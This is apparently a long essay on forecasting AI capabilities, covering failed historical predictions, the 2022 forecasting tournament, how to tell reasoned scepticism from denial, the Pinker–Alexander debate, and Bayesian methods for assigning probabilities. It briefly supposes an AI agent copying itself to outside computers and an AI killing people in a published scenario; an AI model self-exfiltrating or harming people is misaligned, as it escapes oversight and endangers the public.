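
Simon's other famous promise was that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Most people date it to 1965, but Muehlhauser traced it to 1960. He argues that Simon may not have meant human-level AI, because the same passage says that people would keep an advantage in rough physical environments and in work that depends on meeting others face to face. That makes Simon's view of the job market more sensible than the quotation suggests. But that part of the passage is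 about which work would be cheapest to leave to people, and Simon had already said that machines would be technically able to do all of it. Machines still could not do so by 1980 or 1985, twenty years after the two dates.

Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that within a generation "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved". The quotation is genuine, and the forecast failed. By 1982, as Dreyfus pointed out, Minsky was telling a reporter that AI was among the hardest problems science had ever taken on. A more extreme quotation deserves much less trust. In 1970 Life magazine quoted Minsky as promising a machine with average human intelligence in "three to eight years", but he denied having said it. Other researchers in the article also complained of invented quotations, and the writer misspelled the name of the robot he was describing and called Alan Turing "Ronald".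 The 1967 sentence is enough to show that Minsky was too optimistic.

Geoffrey Hinton, one of the researchers behind modern neural networks, told a conference in Toronto in 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now", because within five years such networks would do better than radiologists. He added that it might take ten, which people who quote him usually leave out. Both periods have now passed. AI systems match specialists on some narrow tasks, such as finding certain abnormalities on certain kinds of scan, but hospitals have continued to hire radiologists. In 2025 American training programmes offered a record number of places in diagnostic radiology. Hinton told the New York Times that year that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the reading of images. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. But his original advice was about jobs, and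 a radiologist's job also includes advising other doctors, carrying out procedures and taking legal responsibility for the result.

Forecasts about driverless cars have been wrong in both directions. In 2004 the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane used a left turn across oncoming traffic as an example of a task that would be hard for computers, because they could not imagine anyone writing down the rules a driver follows. By 2010 Google's test cars were driving on public roads. Sergey Brin of Google said in 2012 that ordinary people would experience self-driving cars within five years. Google's sister company Waymo opened a fully driverless service to the public in October 2020, about eight years later, in part of one metropolitan area. Ford announced in 2016 that it would have a car without a steering wheel or pedals in a ride-hailing service by 2021, but it dropped the plan. In 2019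 Elon Musk expected more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road the following year, which did not happen.

### Why a collection of quotations gives no base rate

We can't infer from the quotations that either sceptics or enthusiasts are nearly always wrong, because people remember a prediction mainly when it makes somebody look foolish. A reader may still come to believe this about one group or the other, depending on whether they read the failed denials or the failed promises first.

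Collections of past denials can make experts look far less reliable than they are, because false denials make better stories than correct ones. Suppose that experts make 1,000 denials and 50 turn out to be false. If a collector finds 45 of the false ones and 5 of the 950 correct ones, 90 per cent of the denials in her collection are false, when the true rate is 5 per cent. In 1775 the French Academy of Sciences decided to stop examining proposals for perpetual motion machines and for squaring the circle. It was right about both, yet hardly anyone puts this on a list of great predictions. Few people quote an equally good forecast that Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, made in 1963. He wrote that simulating networks of nerve cells had a long-range future, but that he expected nothing spectacular from it in the next decade or two without a breakthrough in neurophysiology.

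Undated denials have a further problem that more careful collecting would not fix. The statement "no machine will ever do X" can be shown false at any time, but it can't be shown true unless someone finds a proof. A complete list of settled cases would therefore consist almost entirely of failed denials, even if sceptics were right 99 times in 100.

The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke turned a collection of failed denials into a rule. In *Profiles of the Future* (1962) he wrote that when a distinguished but elderly scientist says something is possible, he is almost certainly right, and when he says it is impossible, he is very probably wrong. Clarke's examples included scientists who had dismissed heavier-than-air flight shortly before the Wright brothers flew. But he went looking for failures of imagination, so his examples cannot show how often such denials fail. The first half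 of the law is also hard to test, because time can confirm that something is possible but can never refute it. Simon's predictions about chess and theorems therefore count in favour of the law, although both missed their deadline by three decades. The law is a reasonable warning against accepting a denial because of who makes it, but forecasters cannot get a probability from it.

Collections of promises have their own bias. Muehlhauser notes that the great majority of early AI publications gave no date for human-level AI, and that cautious researchers probably had less reason to publish one than Simon or Minsky did. A survey avoids this bias because it also asks people who would not have published a date. In 1972, 67 British and American computer scientists in or near the field said when they expected machines with adult human intelligence. About 27 per cent said within 20 years, 32 per cent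 said 20 to 50 years, and 42 per cent said longer. Nearly three-quarters therefore expected it to take more than 20 years, which was correct, even though the promises published at the time suggest that the field was far too optimistic.

Armstrong and his colleagues analyzed a database of 257 AI predictions made from 1950 to 2012, which researchers had gathered by searching online. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. The dates varied widely and did not converge over time. Armstrong and his colleagues found no sign that experts' predictions differed from non-experts'. Excluding dates beyond 2100, the standard deviation was 26 years for experts and 27 for non-experts. More than a third of all the predictions put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away, and the predictions that had already failed showed the same pattern.

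Even this is not a random sample. Muehlhauser examined 65 forecasts in a collection that grew out of such searches, and found that 46 came from three sources: the first AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s and one series of interviews. But the results fit what psychologists know about expert judgement. Experts judge well when they get quick feedback on repeated, similar problems, but people who predict when human-level AI will arrive get no feedback for decades.

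Armstrong and colleagues also distinguish goals that need only "grind", meaning steady work and money, from goals that need insight. People can predict grind fairly well, as they have with the growth in the number of transistors on a chip. Insight is much harder to predict, and their example was the Riemann hypothesis. It was a good choice, since Alpöge released his proof a month after Tao had speculated about one by 2050.

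### The 2022 forecasting tournament

Recording forecasts in advance from a fixed group of people, and counting every question afterwards, avoids these problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament* reports the best-known attempt. Between June and October 2022, before ChatGPT came out, 169 people forecast 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. Some were superforecasters, and others were specialists in one of the subjects. They had incentives to be accurate and to make arguments that persuaded the others. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had an answer.

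Four of these were about AI performance. Three were about scores on the benchmarks MATH (problems from school mathematics competitions), MMLU (general knowledge) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). The fourth was about an AI system winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The table shows the average probability each group gave to what then happened.

| Question | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
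|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. But the four mistakes are not independent, because all four results came from the same rapid improvement in language models, and someone who failed to foresee it would have been wrong on all of them. The Olympiad forecast alone proves little. Events to which a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives a 2.3 per cent chance still happen about one time in 43, although a scoring rule will penalise her more than someone who said 8.6 per cent.

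The same people made the opposite mistake about green technology, expecting too much progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide directly from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, against median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The experts' greater optimism about technology made their forecasts more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI but less accurate on climate. Over all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, so the result gives no general reason to prefer either.

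Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, but as individuals they failed to beat two very simple methods, assuming no change and extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, which suits such methods. But on the AI questions, assuming no change would have been a bad mistake. The median of everybody's forecasts was more accurate than the typical individual's by about one standard deviation. It was possibly better than assuming no change, but did not beat extending the trend.

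In the tournament, forecasters' accuracy on the questions resolved so far had almost no correlation with their estimates of the risk of catastrophe by 2100. Their near-term records therefore don't yet help us judge whose view of the distant future is right.

### Forecasts that were too low and forecasts that were too high

An earlier exercise produced an even larger underestimate. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, published forecasts he had commissioned from professional forecasters. The best score on the MATH benchmark was then 6.9 per cent. Their median forecast for the end of June 2022 was 12.7 per cent, but Google's Minerva model reached 50.3 per cent. The forecasters had not expected a score of about 50 per cent until 2025, and Steinhardt had thought even that surprisingly fast. Their forecast for MMLU was also too low, though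 by less. But they overestimated progress on another benchmark, which measured whether image-recognition programs could withstand pictures subtly altered to fool them.

Experts' forecasts of benchmark results may still be too cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up a panel of AI experts that it surveys repeatedly, and in 2026 it wrote that recent benchmark results suggest the panel's median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The panel's median date for AGI, if it arrives this century, was 2050. The definition of AGI is demanding, since AI would have to outperform most professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Nobody can yet say whether 2050 is too late, and low benchmark forecasts are only weak evidence that it is.

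Predictions of general AI have recently erred in the other direction. After GPT-4 came out in March 2023, forecasters on Metaculus thought "weakly general AI" was roughly two or three years away. In July 2026 their median date was August 2028, still about two years away. The resolution criteria may explain part of the delay. They require a single system to pass several tests, including an old video game and a demanding version of the Turing test, and companies have little reason to put one system through all of them. But the criteria were the same in 2023, so the forecasters should have allowed for them.

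*AI 2027*, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four others published in April 2025, also described faster progress than occurred that year. In it, an AI company has a system better than the best human programmers by March 2027 and a superintelligence by the end of that year. Members of the team later checked the scenario's figures for 2025 and found that progress had been about two-thirds as fast as they had written. The scenario had AI agents scoring 85 per cent on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of 2025, and the best score that summer was about 75 per cent. The scenario was still much closer to the real pace than a forecast of very little progress would have been. Kokotajlo's own median for AGI at the time was 2028, and some of his colleagues expected it later, though people often treat the scenario as the team's central forecast.

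### What holds up

The record does not support a rule that sceptics, or enthusiasts, are usually wrong. Nor does it show that people underestimate AI on narrow tests and overestimate it everywhere else, since Simon's forecast for chess, a very narrow test, was 30 years too early. Simon had different evidence from the forecasters of the 2020s. He reasoned from a few programs that played poor chess to one that would beat the champion, with no record of steady improvement in between. Steinhardt's forecasters and the people in the 2022 tournament expected less progress than followed, even though larger models had been doing measurably better on many tasks for several years.

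Forecasters have therefore tended to be too optimistic when they took a first success as a sign that the goal was near, and too pessimistic when a measured trend was already steep. This is a reason to start from a benchmark's trend, if it has one, and to depart from it only for a stated reason, such as a score close to its maximum. Even this can be too cautious. Bostrom extended the trend for Go in 2014, and a new method achieved the projected result eight years earlier than the trend implied.

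Promises about jobs, cars and whole professions have failed more consistently, even when the technology was improving quickly. Hinton and the car makers knew much more about their machines than their critics did, but the outcomes they predicted also depended on rare situations, regulators, costs and parts of the work that no test measured. The record supports sceptics who doubt that such an outcome will happen by a given date, but offers little support to those who say the machine will never manage the task.

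Some of the tournament's remaining questions will test whether forecasters' caution about benchmarks extends to general AI. One is whether Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. In 2022 the superforecasters put the probability at 1 per cent and the experts put it at 9 per cent.

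## Telling reasoned scepticism from dogmatic denial

The Greek philosopher Sextus Empiricus, who wrote around AD 200, begins his *Outlines of Pyrrhonism* by dividing people who investigate a question into those who say they have found the truth, those who say nobody can find it, and those who are still looking. He called only the last group sceptics. By his usage, someone who says that no test has yet shown AI doing original research may well be a sceptic, but someone who says AI will never do it is not, because she has stopped looking.

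Sextus's sceptics suspended judgement. A forecaster has to give a probability, so the closest she can come is to change it when new evidence arrives.

In the late 1890s the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce proposed the rule "Do not block the way of inquiry". One way to block it, he wrote, is to declare that people can never know some particular thing. His example was the French philosopher Auguste Comte, who wrote in 1835 that astronomers could learn the sizes, distances and movements of the stars but never their chemical composition. Comte reasoned that people can only look at stars, not take samples of them. That was true, but each element absorbs light of particular colours and so leaves dark lines in a star's spectrum. Joseph Fraunhofer had mapped hundreds of such lines in sunlight about twenty years before Comte wrote, though nobody knew what they meant until Gustav Kirchhoff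 and Robert Bunsen worked it out around 1860.

Comte correctly described what one method could not do, but wrongly assumed that there would never be another method. Under Peirce's rule, he could still have said that he saw no way to do it, or given it a low probability.

### Qualifications, patches and the burden of proof

People can also protect a claim by qualifying it until nothing could count against it. In *Theology and Falsification* (1950), the philosopher Antony Flew imagined two explorers who find a clearing with flowers and weeds. One says that a gardener tends it. They keep watch, put up an electric fence and patrol with bloodhounds, but no gardener appears. The believer replies that the gardener is invisible, then that he has no scent and does not feel shocks. The other explorer asks how such a gardener differs from no gardener. Flew called this "death by a thousand qualifications",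 and asked believers what would have to happen to convince them they were wrong.

The philosopher Basil Mitchell replied that people can reasonably keep a belief despite some contrary evidence. In his example, a resistance fighter trusts a stranger who claims to be secretly on his side but sometimes appears to help the enemy. The fighter admits that this counts against the stranger, but not enough to end his trust. Mitchell's approach improves on Flew's question because few serious views about AI would collapse after a single result. It is fairer to ask what would count against a view, and how much, than to demand one decisive refutation.

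Imre Lakatos, a philosopher of science, argued in 1970 that scientists rightly protect their central ideas by adjusting secondary ones. He judged these adjustments by whether they led to new predictions that came true. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers kept Newton's theory and proposed an unseen planet, and in 1846 they found Neptune close to where they had calculated it would be. They tried the same with Mercury, but the planet they proposed, Vulcan, did not exist. Lakatos called a research programme "degenerating" if its supporters only adjust it after each surprise to fit what has already happened.

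Imre Lakatos set no deadline for abandoning a degenerating research programme, because such a programme can recover. Neural networks were out of favour for years after 1969, and the researchers who persisted with them turned out to be right. His friend Paul Feyerabend objected that a standard with no time limit hardly tells anyone what to do. Forecasters can partly solve this by adding a date. For example, a critic who attributes LLMs' failures to a design flaw can list ten tasks that next year's models should still fail. If the models fail most of them but pass similar tasks that the flaw should not affect, that is some evidence for the explanation.

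The sociologist Marcello Truzzi helped to found an American committee for investigating paranormal claims in 1976, but left because he thought it too eager to debunk them. In *On Pseudo-Skepticism* (1987) he wrote that a person who calls a claim unproven has nothing to prove, but anyone who says that it is false, or that a result came from some particular error, has made a claim and needs evidence too. So a critic can say "nobody has ruled out contamination" without supplying evidence, but one who says "the model passed because of contamination" needs some sign that the questions were in its training data.

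### Four questions

These ideas suggest a short test for anyone who makes a claim about what AI can or cannot do:

1. Do they say what would change their mind, and by roughly how much?
2. Do they concede claims that have failed?
3. Do they hold people and machines to one standard?
4. Is the claim only as wide as the evidence for it?

Believers in rapid progress can fail each of these questions as easily as doubters can.

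| Question | How a doubter can fail | How a believer can fail |
|---|---|---|
| What would change their mind | Calls any success mere imitation | Says it will happen "eventually" |
| Conceding failed claims | Says that a test never mattered once AI has passed it | Quietly moves a missed date back |
| One standard | Treats a model's slips as proof that it cannot reason, but forgives the same slips in people | Compares a model's best of 100 attempts with a person's only attempt |
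| Width of the claim | Concludes from one model's failure that no machine can do it | Concludes from a benchmark that AI can do the whole job |

An argument can do well on one of these questions and badly on another. Landgrebe and Smith, who argue that mathematics rules out AGI, predict that machines will fail on constantly renewed test material, which can be checked. But their conclusion covers every machine anyone could ever build, which is far broader than their evidence supports.

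### When every objection is reasonable

A person can make several objections that may each be sound but together rule out every kind of evidence in advance. *The Inconsistency Critique* (Petruzella, 2025) describes this problem in a debate about what AI systems say of their own inner states, such as "I find this problem interesting". People commonly dismiss a system's behaviour as evidence of experience because it could behave that way without experiencing anything. They dismiss its statements because training shaped them, its design because nobody knows which designs are enough for consciousness, and its internal activity because that might be "merely functional".

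Petruzella calls such a set of defences an "epistemic immune system". It produces a new objection whenever somebody answers an old one, and the people who rely on it never say beforehand what would satisfy them. He also finds that people apply a double standard. They tend to believe a system when it denies having feelings but blame its training when it claims to have them, although training shapes both answers. He takes no position on whether AI systems have inner states.

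The idea also applies to abilities, with some care. Suppose an AI system solves a hard mathematical problem. A critic can object that the solution was already in print, as it was for the ten Erdős problems in October 2025. If it was new, an expert may have guided the system, as Alpöge guided Claude. If the guidance was slight, the system may have needed an enormous number of attempts. If it needed few, the critic can still say that it does not understand the answer. Each of these objections has been fair for some real result. To find out whether together they rule out any possible counterexample, one can ask the critic whether it would count as success if a system solved an unpublished problem without expert help, in at most 100 attempts, and then answered an examiner's questions about the proof. A critic who says yes has set a hard test that AI could pass.

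Petruzella's argument has two limits when used this way. First, outside evidence may be unable to settle questions about inner states, in which case the difficulty comes from the question rather than from anyone's stubbornness. Most abilities can be checked, as can factual answers, which Petruzella notes is why people trust AI on factual matters. Second, he writes about "our" practices, those of a whole society. If one critic worries about contamination, another about cost and a third about human help, each might change their mind after the right experiment, but together they would look dogmatic to anyone who treated them as one person.

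### The quarrel over "AI denialism"

In December 2025 Louis Rosenberg, who runs Unanimous AI, published *The rise of AI denialism* in Big Think. He argued that society had entered denial, the first stage of grief, because people feared losing their "cognitive supremacy" to machines. He was criticising pundits who called AI's output "slop", said that rapid progress was ending or dismissed the boom as a bubble. The political scientist Yascha Mounk has also accused AI's critics of denial.

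Only one of Rosenberg's examples, the claim that rapid progress was ending, is a forecast about AI's abilities. "Slop" is a judgement of quality, and a bubble is a claim about prices, which can collapse while the technology keeps improving, as the share prices of internet companies did in 2000. The mathematical results of 2026 count heavily against the forecast that progress was ending, but a person can make a bad forecast without refusing to face facts.

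In Mind Matters' *Heavens! Are You an AI Denialist?*, the lawyer Richard Stevens defines denialism as the systematic rejection of established facts despite overwhelming evidence. He distinguishes it from denial, a psychological reaction to something unwelcome. He argues that Rosenberg moves from one to the other, which makes people who disagree with him appear to have an emotional problem. He also complains that Rosenberg names none of the critics. By Stevens's definition, claiming that AI systems never improve would be denialism, but most criticism of AI is nothing like that.

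Both men have an interest in the outcome. Rosenberg's company sells AI, and Stevens is a fellow of the Discovery Institute, which is best known for promoting intelligent design and whose AI centre defends "human exceptionalism". But Stevens is right that a theory about why people doubt something cannot show that their doubts are wrong.

Bender (2026), in *Resistance Isn't Denialism*, objects to the label for another reason. She says she and her allies are neither afraid nor badly informed. They reject the premises that "AI" is a single thing, that it is inevitable and that it holds great promise, and they would rather discuss data centres, labour and the theft of artists' work. Ethan Mollick, a business school professor, wanted more critics to help design stringent tests of what AI can do. Bender replies that it isn't her job to set up test cases that companies can use to "prove" how useful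 their systems are.

That is a reasonable position for somebody who opposes a project on moral or political grounds. But when she also says what the technology can't do, refusing to help choose a test gives her less standing to complain about the tests that companies choose. Her 2020 paper with Koller did propose a test, responding to a plea for help against a bear, and models have since passed it.

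The public-health researchers Pascal Diethelm and Martin McKee give the charge more precise content. In *Denialism: what is it and how should scientists respond?* (2009), they describe it as using rhetoric to create the appearance of a legitimate debate where none exists, in order to reject something on which scientists agree. Their cases include people who deny that HIV causes AIDS or that smoking causes cancer. They list five features:

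- claims of a conspiracy among scientists;
- fake experts, often along with attacks on real ones;
- selective use of evidence;
- impossible expectations of what research can deliver;
- misrepresentation and logical fallacies.

The definition does not fit most disputes about AI's future, because there is no scientific consensus to reject. Rosenberg's statement that AI "will soon inhabit all aspects of our lives" is a forecast, so doubting it doesn't deny an established fact. The definition comes closer to fitting someone who insists that models can't do what independent checkers have confirmed they have done. If she dismissed the Lean certificate for the Riemann hypothesis as a plot between Anthropic and the organisations that issued it, she would very clearly show the first feature, conspiracy theory. But pointing out that AI companies profit from exciting news is not a conspiracy theory.

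The second feature is hard to apply because people disagree about who the experts are. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* reports Bender's complaint that news coverage treats people in the industry as authorities and either ignores critics or relegates them to a "sceptics box". Engineers at AI companies know more about unreleased models, but that does not make them experts on labour markets or language. Both sides commonly use selective evidence, with doubters collecting silly chatbot answers and companies listing their successes without their failures. The fourth feature, impossible expectations, is the most useful for judging a doubter, because checking for it is close to asking what would change her mind.

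### Pinker and Alexander

A public argument in September 2026 is a good case for applying the test. On 20 September Scott Alexander challenged the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker to a public debate about the dangers of AI. Pinker had called fears that AI would destroy humanity preposterous. Six days later, Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*. He wrote that formal debates reward clever retorts and reduce complex issues to two sides, and that any bet between them should be on verifiable predictions, not an audience's vote. He still considered most of the doomsday scenarios preposterous, but said that an attack on an idea is not an attack on the person who holds it.

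Pinker argues, among other things, that the scenarios treat intelligence as a quantity that runs from animals through people to an all-knowing machine. In his view, every intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

In his reply, Alexander wrote that his argument needs no such theory, because GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, and GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6. He cited research in which a single factor accounted for about 80 per cent of the variation in AI models' scores on very different benchmarks. Similarly, people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. He also recalled a 2017 joke paper arguing that machines could never be larger than people because size has many dimensions, even though a cruise ship is clearly bigger than a person.

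This is a strong reply to the idea that nobody can meaningfully compare intelligence, but a weaker one to the rest of Pinker's argument. If a model has to wait months for the results of an experiment, scoring higher on every benchmark may not shorten the wait. A correlation between scores also doesn't show where human ability lies on each scale. Models may improve at everything together and still pass people at proofs years before they pass them at choosing research questions. Alexander accepts that AI's abilities are uneven in this way, but expects it to overtake people even in its weak areas if it keeps improving.

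Alexander also went through Pinker's record and wrote that Pinker had seemed to find further progress implausible at each stage: in 2019, around the release of GPT-2; in 2022, during an argument over whether larger models would stop making simple arithmetic mistakes; and in 2023, when Pinker pointed out that models could not work out that a person who was alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon. Alexander has clearly won on the second. The third is less clear, because he quotes Pinker as saying "I doubt it will improve exponentially", and models could improve a great deal without improving exponentially.

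Pinker admits that he underestimated how capable LLMs would become and did not expect companies to release them so recklessly, according to the Chinese news site IThome, which relayed a report in The Decoder. IThome also reports that he takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and uncontrolled AI agents seriously. At least on this second-hand account, he has made concessions and so meets the second condition of the test. He also does well on the third, since he says that people and machines alike are good at some problems and bad at others. On the first, he has said what kind of bet he would accept but has not yet named a prediction. Nobody could collect on a bet about human extinction, so a useful bet would have to concern an earlier step, such as whether an AI agent will copy itself to outside computers and keep running there for a month.

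His mistakes about capability also don't settle whether AI is dangerous. IThome reports him as saying that doomsday scenarios confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate. That could be true even of a machine far more capable than he expected, although his record is a reason to give less weight to his guesses about future capabilities.

Alexander does worse when he writes of AI's growing intelligence, "At some point, this intelligence will exceed human intelligence." No delay could refute this, because if AI still lacks some human ability in 2040, "some point" may be 2050. He accepts that progress will level off eventually, but argues that nobody has a compelling reason to expect this to happen just below the human level. So a long plateau there would presumably count against him, but he does not say how long it would have to last. Forecasters could easily turn his sentence into a forecast,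 for instance that by the end of 2030 an AI system will be given only a research question and write a paper that a leading conference accepts. Rosenberg's "soon" also needs to be replaced with a dated forecast.

Alexander has committed to dates elsewhere, both in his bet on image generators and in *AI 2027*, which he helped to write. He also withdrew his claim to have won the bet when outsiders found that he had made it too early.

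On 23 November, Pinker (2026) noted in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* that Alexander has put the probability that AI will wipe out humanity at between one in five and one in three without saying by when. That is a fair criticism, since nobody can score a probability with no date. Pinker also pointed out that 2027, which the scenario's team had called the single most likely year, was about six weeks away, though he added that their median dates were somewhat later. But 2027 was their most likely year for AGI, and in the passage Pinker quotes, the AI kills people in mid-2030. If 2027 ends without AGI, the team's most likely year will have been wrong, but the absence of a catastrophe by then will be almost no evidence about the scenario's ending.

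The test should ignore the personal side of the quarrel between Alexander and Pinker, because rudeness is poor evidence of dogmatism and many polite people never change their minds. Alexander called Pinker's public writing on the subject dishonourable and accused him of spreading claims that people fear AI because they are male or live unconventionally. Pinker denied making personal attacks.

### Responsible scepticism, according to Dan Williams

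In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (22 November 2026), the philosopher Dan Williams sets out what he calls the superintelligence perspective, the view that within a few years AI will do most of the work of building better AI, that this will quickly produce systems far more capable than any person, and that those systems will transform the world soon afterwards. Each part combines a claim about direction with a claim about speed and scale. Williams says that "responsible" sceptics, among whom he includes Pinker, mainly dispute the speed and scale.

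According to Williams, responsible sceptics do not dismiss current systems as fancy autocomplete, deny abilities these systems have or are clearly about to have, or confidently predict that deep learning will soon "hit a wall". They also do not assume that human abilities depend on something mysterious that no machine could reproduce. Williams broadly shares their scepticism but admits that he knows of no conclusive argument for it. He concludes that responsible sceptics must accept that their opponents may be right, and that governments and others should take this possibility seriously when they make decisions.

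This is more candid than most writing on either side, and it meets the test's requirement that a claim be no wider than its evidence. But some of his conditions concern what a person believes rather than how she holds the belief. Suppose a researcher predicts that LLMs will stop improving by the end of 2028, explains why, names the benchmarks and promises to concede if scores keep rising. If she was confident, Williams would have to call her irresponsible, even though by the test she is a reasoned sceptic, if perhaps a mistaken one. The condition about abilities that AI is "clearly on track" to have raises a similar problem, since sceptics and believers often disagree about whether AI is on track to have them.

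The word "directionally" also needs care. If the claim is only that AI will become more capable and matter more, almost any progress confirms it, and even most sceptics agree. It becomes substantial when somebody adds an amount and a date, which are the parts Williams doubts.

### Where the test gives no verdict

A single article or post is seldom enough to tell a reasoned sceptic from a dogmatist. Someone who has just predicted that AI will fail at a task has had no chance to concede or make excuses, and people often write more confidently than they think. The evidence is much better after a few years of results. Bryan Caplan changed his mind about the technology within months of betting against AI on his economics exams, while still defending his remaining chance of winning. Gary Marcus, who had no stake in Alexander's bet on images, accepted that Alexander had won but kept his broader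 criticism, and gave a date by which later models could show it to be wrong. Someone who had read only their first statements might have taken either of them for a dogmatist.

The test is also of little use for claims with no observable outcome, such as the claim that a machine that does everything a mathematician does still lacks understanding. A person who holds this view can't name a result that would change her mind, but she may have good philosophical reasons for it. She is dogmatic only if she uses the view to deny what the machine can do. Moral objections to AI fall outside the test for the same reason.

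Finally, a dogmatist may be right. In 1775, the French Academy of Sciences stopped examining attempts to square the circle, though it had no proof that the task was impossible. Ferdinand von Lindemann published a proof in 1882. In the meantime, an amateur could have accused the Academy of blocking inquiry, but his construction would still have been wrong. If a critic of AI fails all four questions, a forecaster should give little weight to the critic's confidence, but she still has to look at the evidence about what the AI can do.

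## Putting a probability on the claim and revising it

A forecaster who has examined the grounds for a claim that AI cannot do something still has to express her doubts as a number. The easiest number to work with is the probability that AI will do it by a stated date. Subtracting that from one gives the probability that the claim holds until then.

### Why the number should rarely be zero

Bayes' rule describes how evidence should change a probability. It is simplest to use with odds, so that a probability of 20 per cent becomes odds of 1 to 4. The forecaster multiplies her odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the event is coming than if it is not:

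new odds = old odds × P(evidence | event) ÷ P(evidence | no event)

The vertical bar means "given". Say one sceptic gives an event a 1 in 1,000 chance and another gives it zero. A result then appears that is 1,000 times more probable if the event is coming than if it is not. The first sceptic moves to about 50 per cent. The second stays at zero, however many such results appear, because zero multiplied by any number is still zero.

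The statistician Dennis Lindley named the advice to avoid probabilities of zero and one "Cromwell's rule", after Oliver Cromwell, who in August 1650 urged the General Assembly of the Church of Scotland to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". Lindley would have given even the claim that the moon is made of green cheese a one-in-a-million chance. If he had given it zero, an army of astronauts returning with samples of the cheese could not have changed his mind.

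A wrong zero also ruins a forecaster's record under the log score, a common way to grade forecasts. The score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened, so lower is better.

| Probability given to the event | Score if it happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.30 | 0.11 |
| 1% | 4.61 | 0.01 |
| 0.1% | 6.91 | 0.001 |
| 0 | Infinite | 0 |

A forecaster who lowers her probability from 1 per cent to zero improves her logarithmic score by 0.01 if the event doesn't happen, but if it does, her average score becomes infinite and later successes can't bring it down.

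Lindley made an exception for statements that are true or false by logic alone. A forecaster can safely assign zero probability to anyone finding weights that let a single-layer perceptron compute XOR, or writing a program that solves the halting problem, because theorems rule out exactly those things. The exception doesn't cover a program that correctly judges whether 99 per cent of ordinary software will halt, because the halting theorem doesn't rule that out. A perpetual motion machine would break a law of physics, not of logic, so its probability is minute but not zero. On a forecasting site, even a logical impossibility may deserve 0.1 per cent, because the person who resolves the question can make a mistake.

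### When the denial rests on an argument

Most arguments that AI cannot do something are less secure than the perceptron theorem, and the forecaster has to allow for the chance that they are wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula for this. They were writing about catastrophes such as asteroid impacts, but the formula applies to any event X and any argument A:

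P(X) = P(X | A is sound) × P(A is sound) + P(X | A is unsound) × P(A is unsound)

A proof that X cannot happen shows only that X has zero probability if the proof is sound. If a forecaster is 90 per cent confident that the proof is sound, and thinks X would have a 30 per cent chance if it is unsound, she should give X a probability of 0.3 × 0.1, or 3 per cent. If she is only 60 per cent confident in the proof, she should give X 0.3 × 0.4, or 12 per cent.

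The 30 per cent is easy to get wrong. The forecaster should take it from trends and past cases, as she would if nobody had offered a proof of impossibility, because a flaw in the proof does not show that the thing will happen.

Ord and colleagues suggest estimating how far to trust an argument by judging its theory, model and calculations separately and multiplying the results. For example, a forecaster assessing a proof that learning systems can never hold a job might be 95 per cent sure of the background theory, 65 per cent sure that the mathematical model describes real systems and 98 per cent sure that the algebra is right. The product is about 60 per cent. The model is the weakest part, as it was in the proof that human behaviour is too hard to learn, so checking the algebra again would hardly help.

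Even careful published work contains mistakes. One study that Ord and colleagues cite estimated that between 0.1 and 1 per cent of biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals faced the scrutiny that leading ones do. Another found errors in roughly 11 per cent of the statistical results it sampled from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, mostly from rounding and copying. Few of those errors would overturn a paper, but they suggest that 99.9 per cent confidence is too high for a new argument about all possible machines.

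A second argument helps if it is independent of the first. If we are 90 per cent confident in each of two independent proofs, the chance that both fail is 1 per cent, and the probability of X falls from 3 per cent with one proof to 0.3 per cent with both. But if both proofs assume that a machine must model the brain to match it, an error in that assumption would invalidate both, so the second proof adds little.

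The formula also lowers forecasts that are too high. If a company's plan has a 99 per cent chance of success when its reasoning is sound and a 30 per cent chance when it is not, a forecaster who is 60 per cent confident in the reasoning should give the plan a 71 per cent chance.

### From "never" to dated windows

A claim that AI will "never" do something is easier to work with when restated as a chance of success per year. If that chance is a constant h, the probability of at least one success in n years is 1 − (1 − h)ⁿ. At 10 per cent a year, the probability over five years is 41 per cent.

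| Chance per year | 1 year | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 10% | 18% | 33% |
| 10% | 10% | 41% | 65% | 88% |
| 25% | 25% | 76% | 94% | Over 99% |

The table also shows why "no change" is an excellent forecast over short periods and a terrible one over long periods. If the chance of success is 10 per cent a year, it is below 1 per cent in any one month, so someone who predicts no success each month will be right more than 99 times in 100. A prediction of no success over 20 years will be wrong seven times in eight. Assuming no change did well on the short-run questions of the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, but nobody should expect it to do as well on the questions that run to 2050 or 2100.

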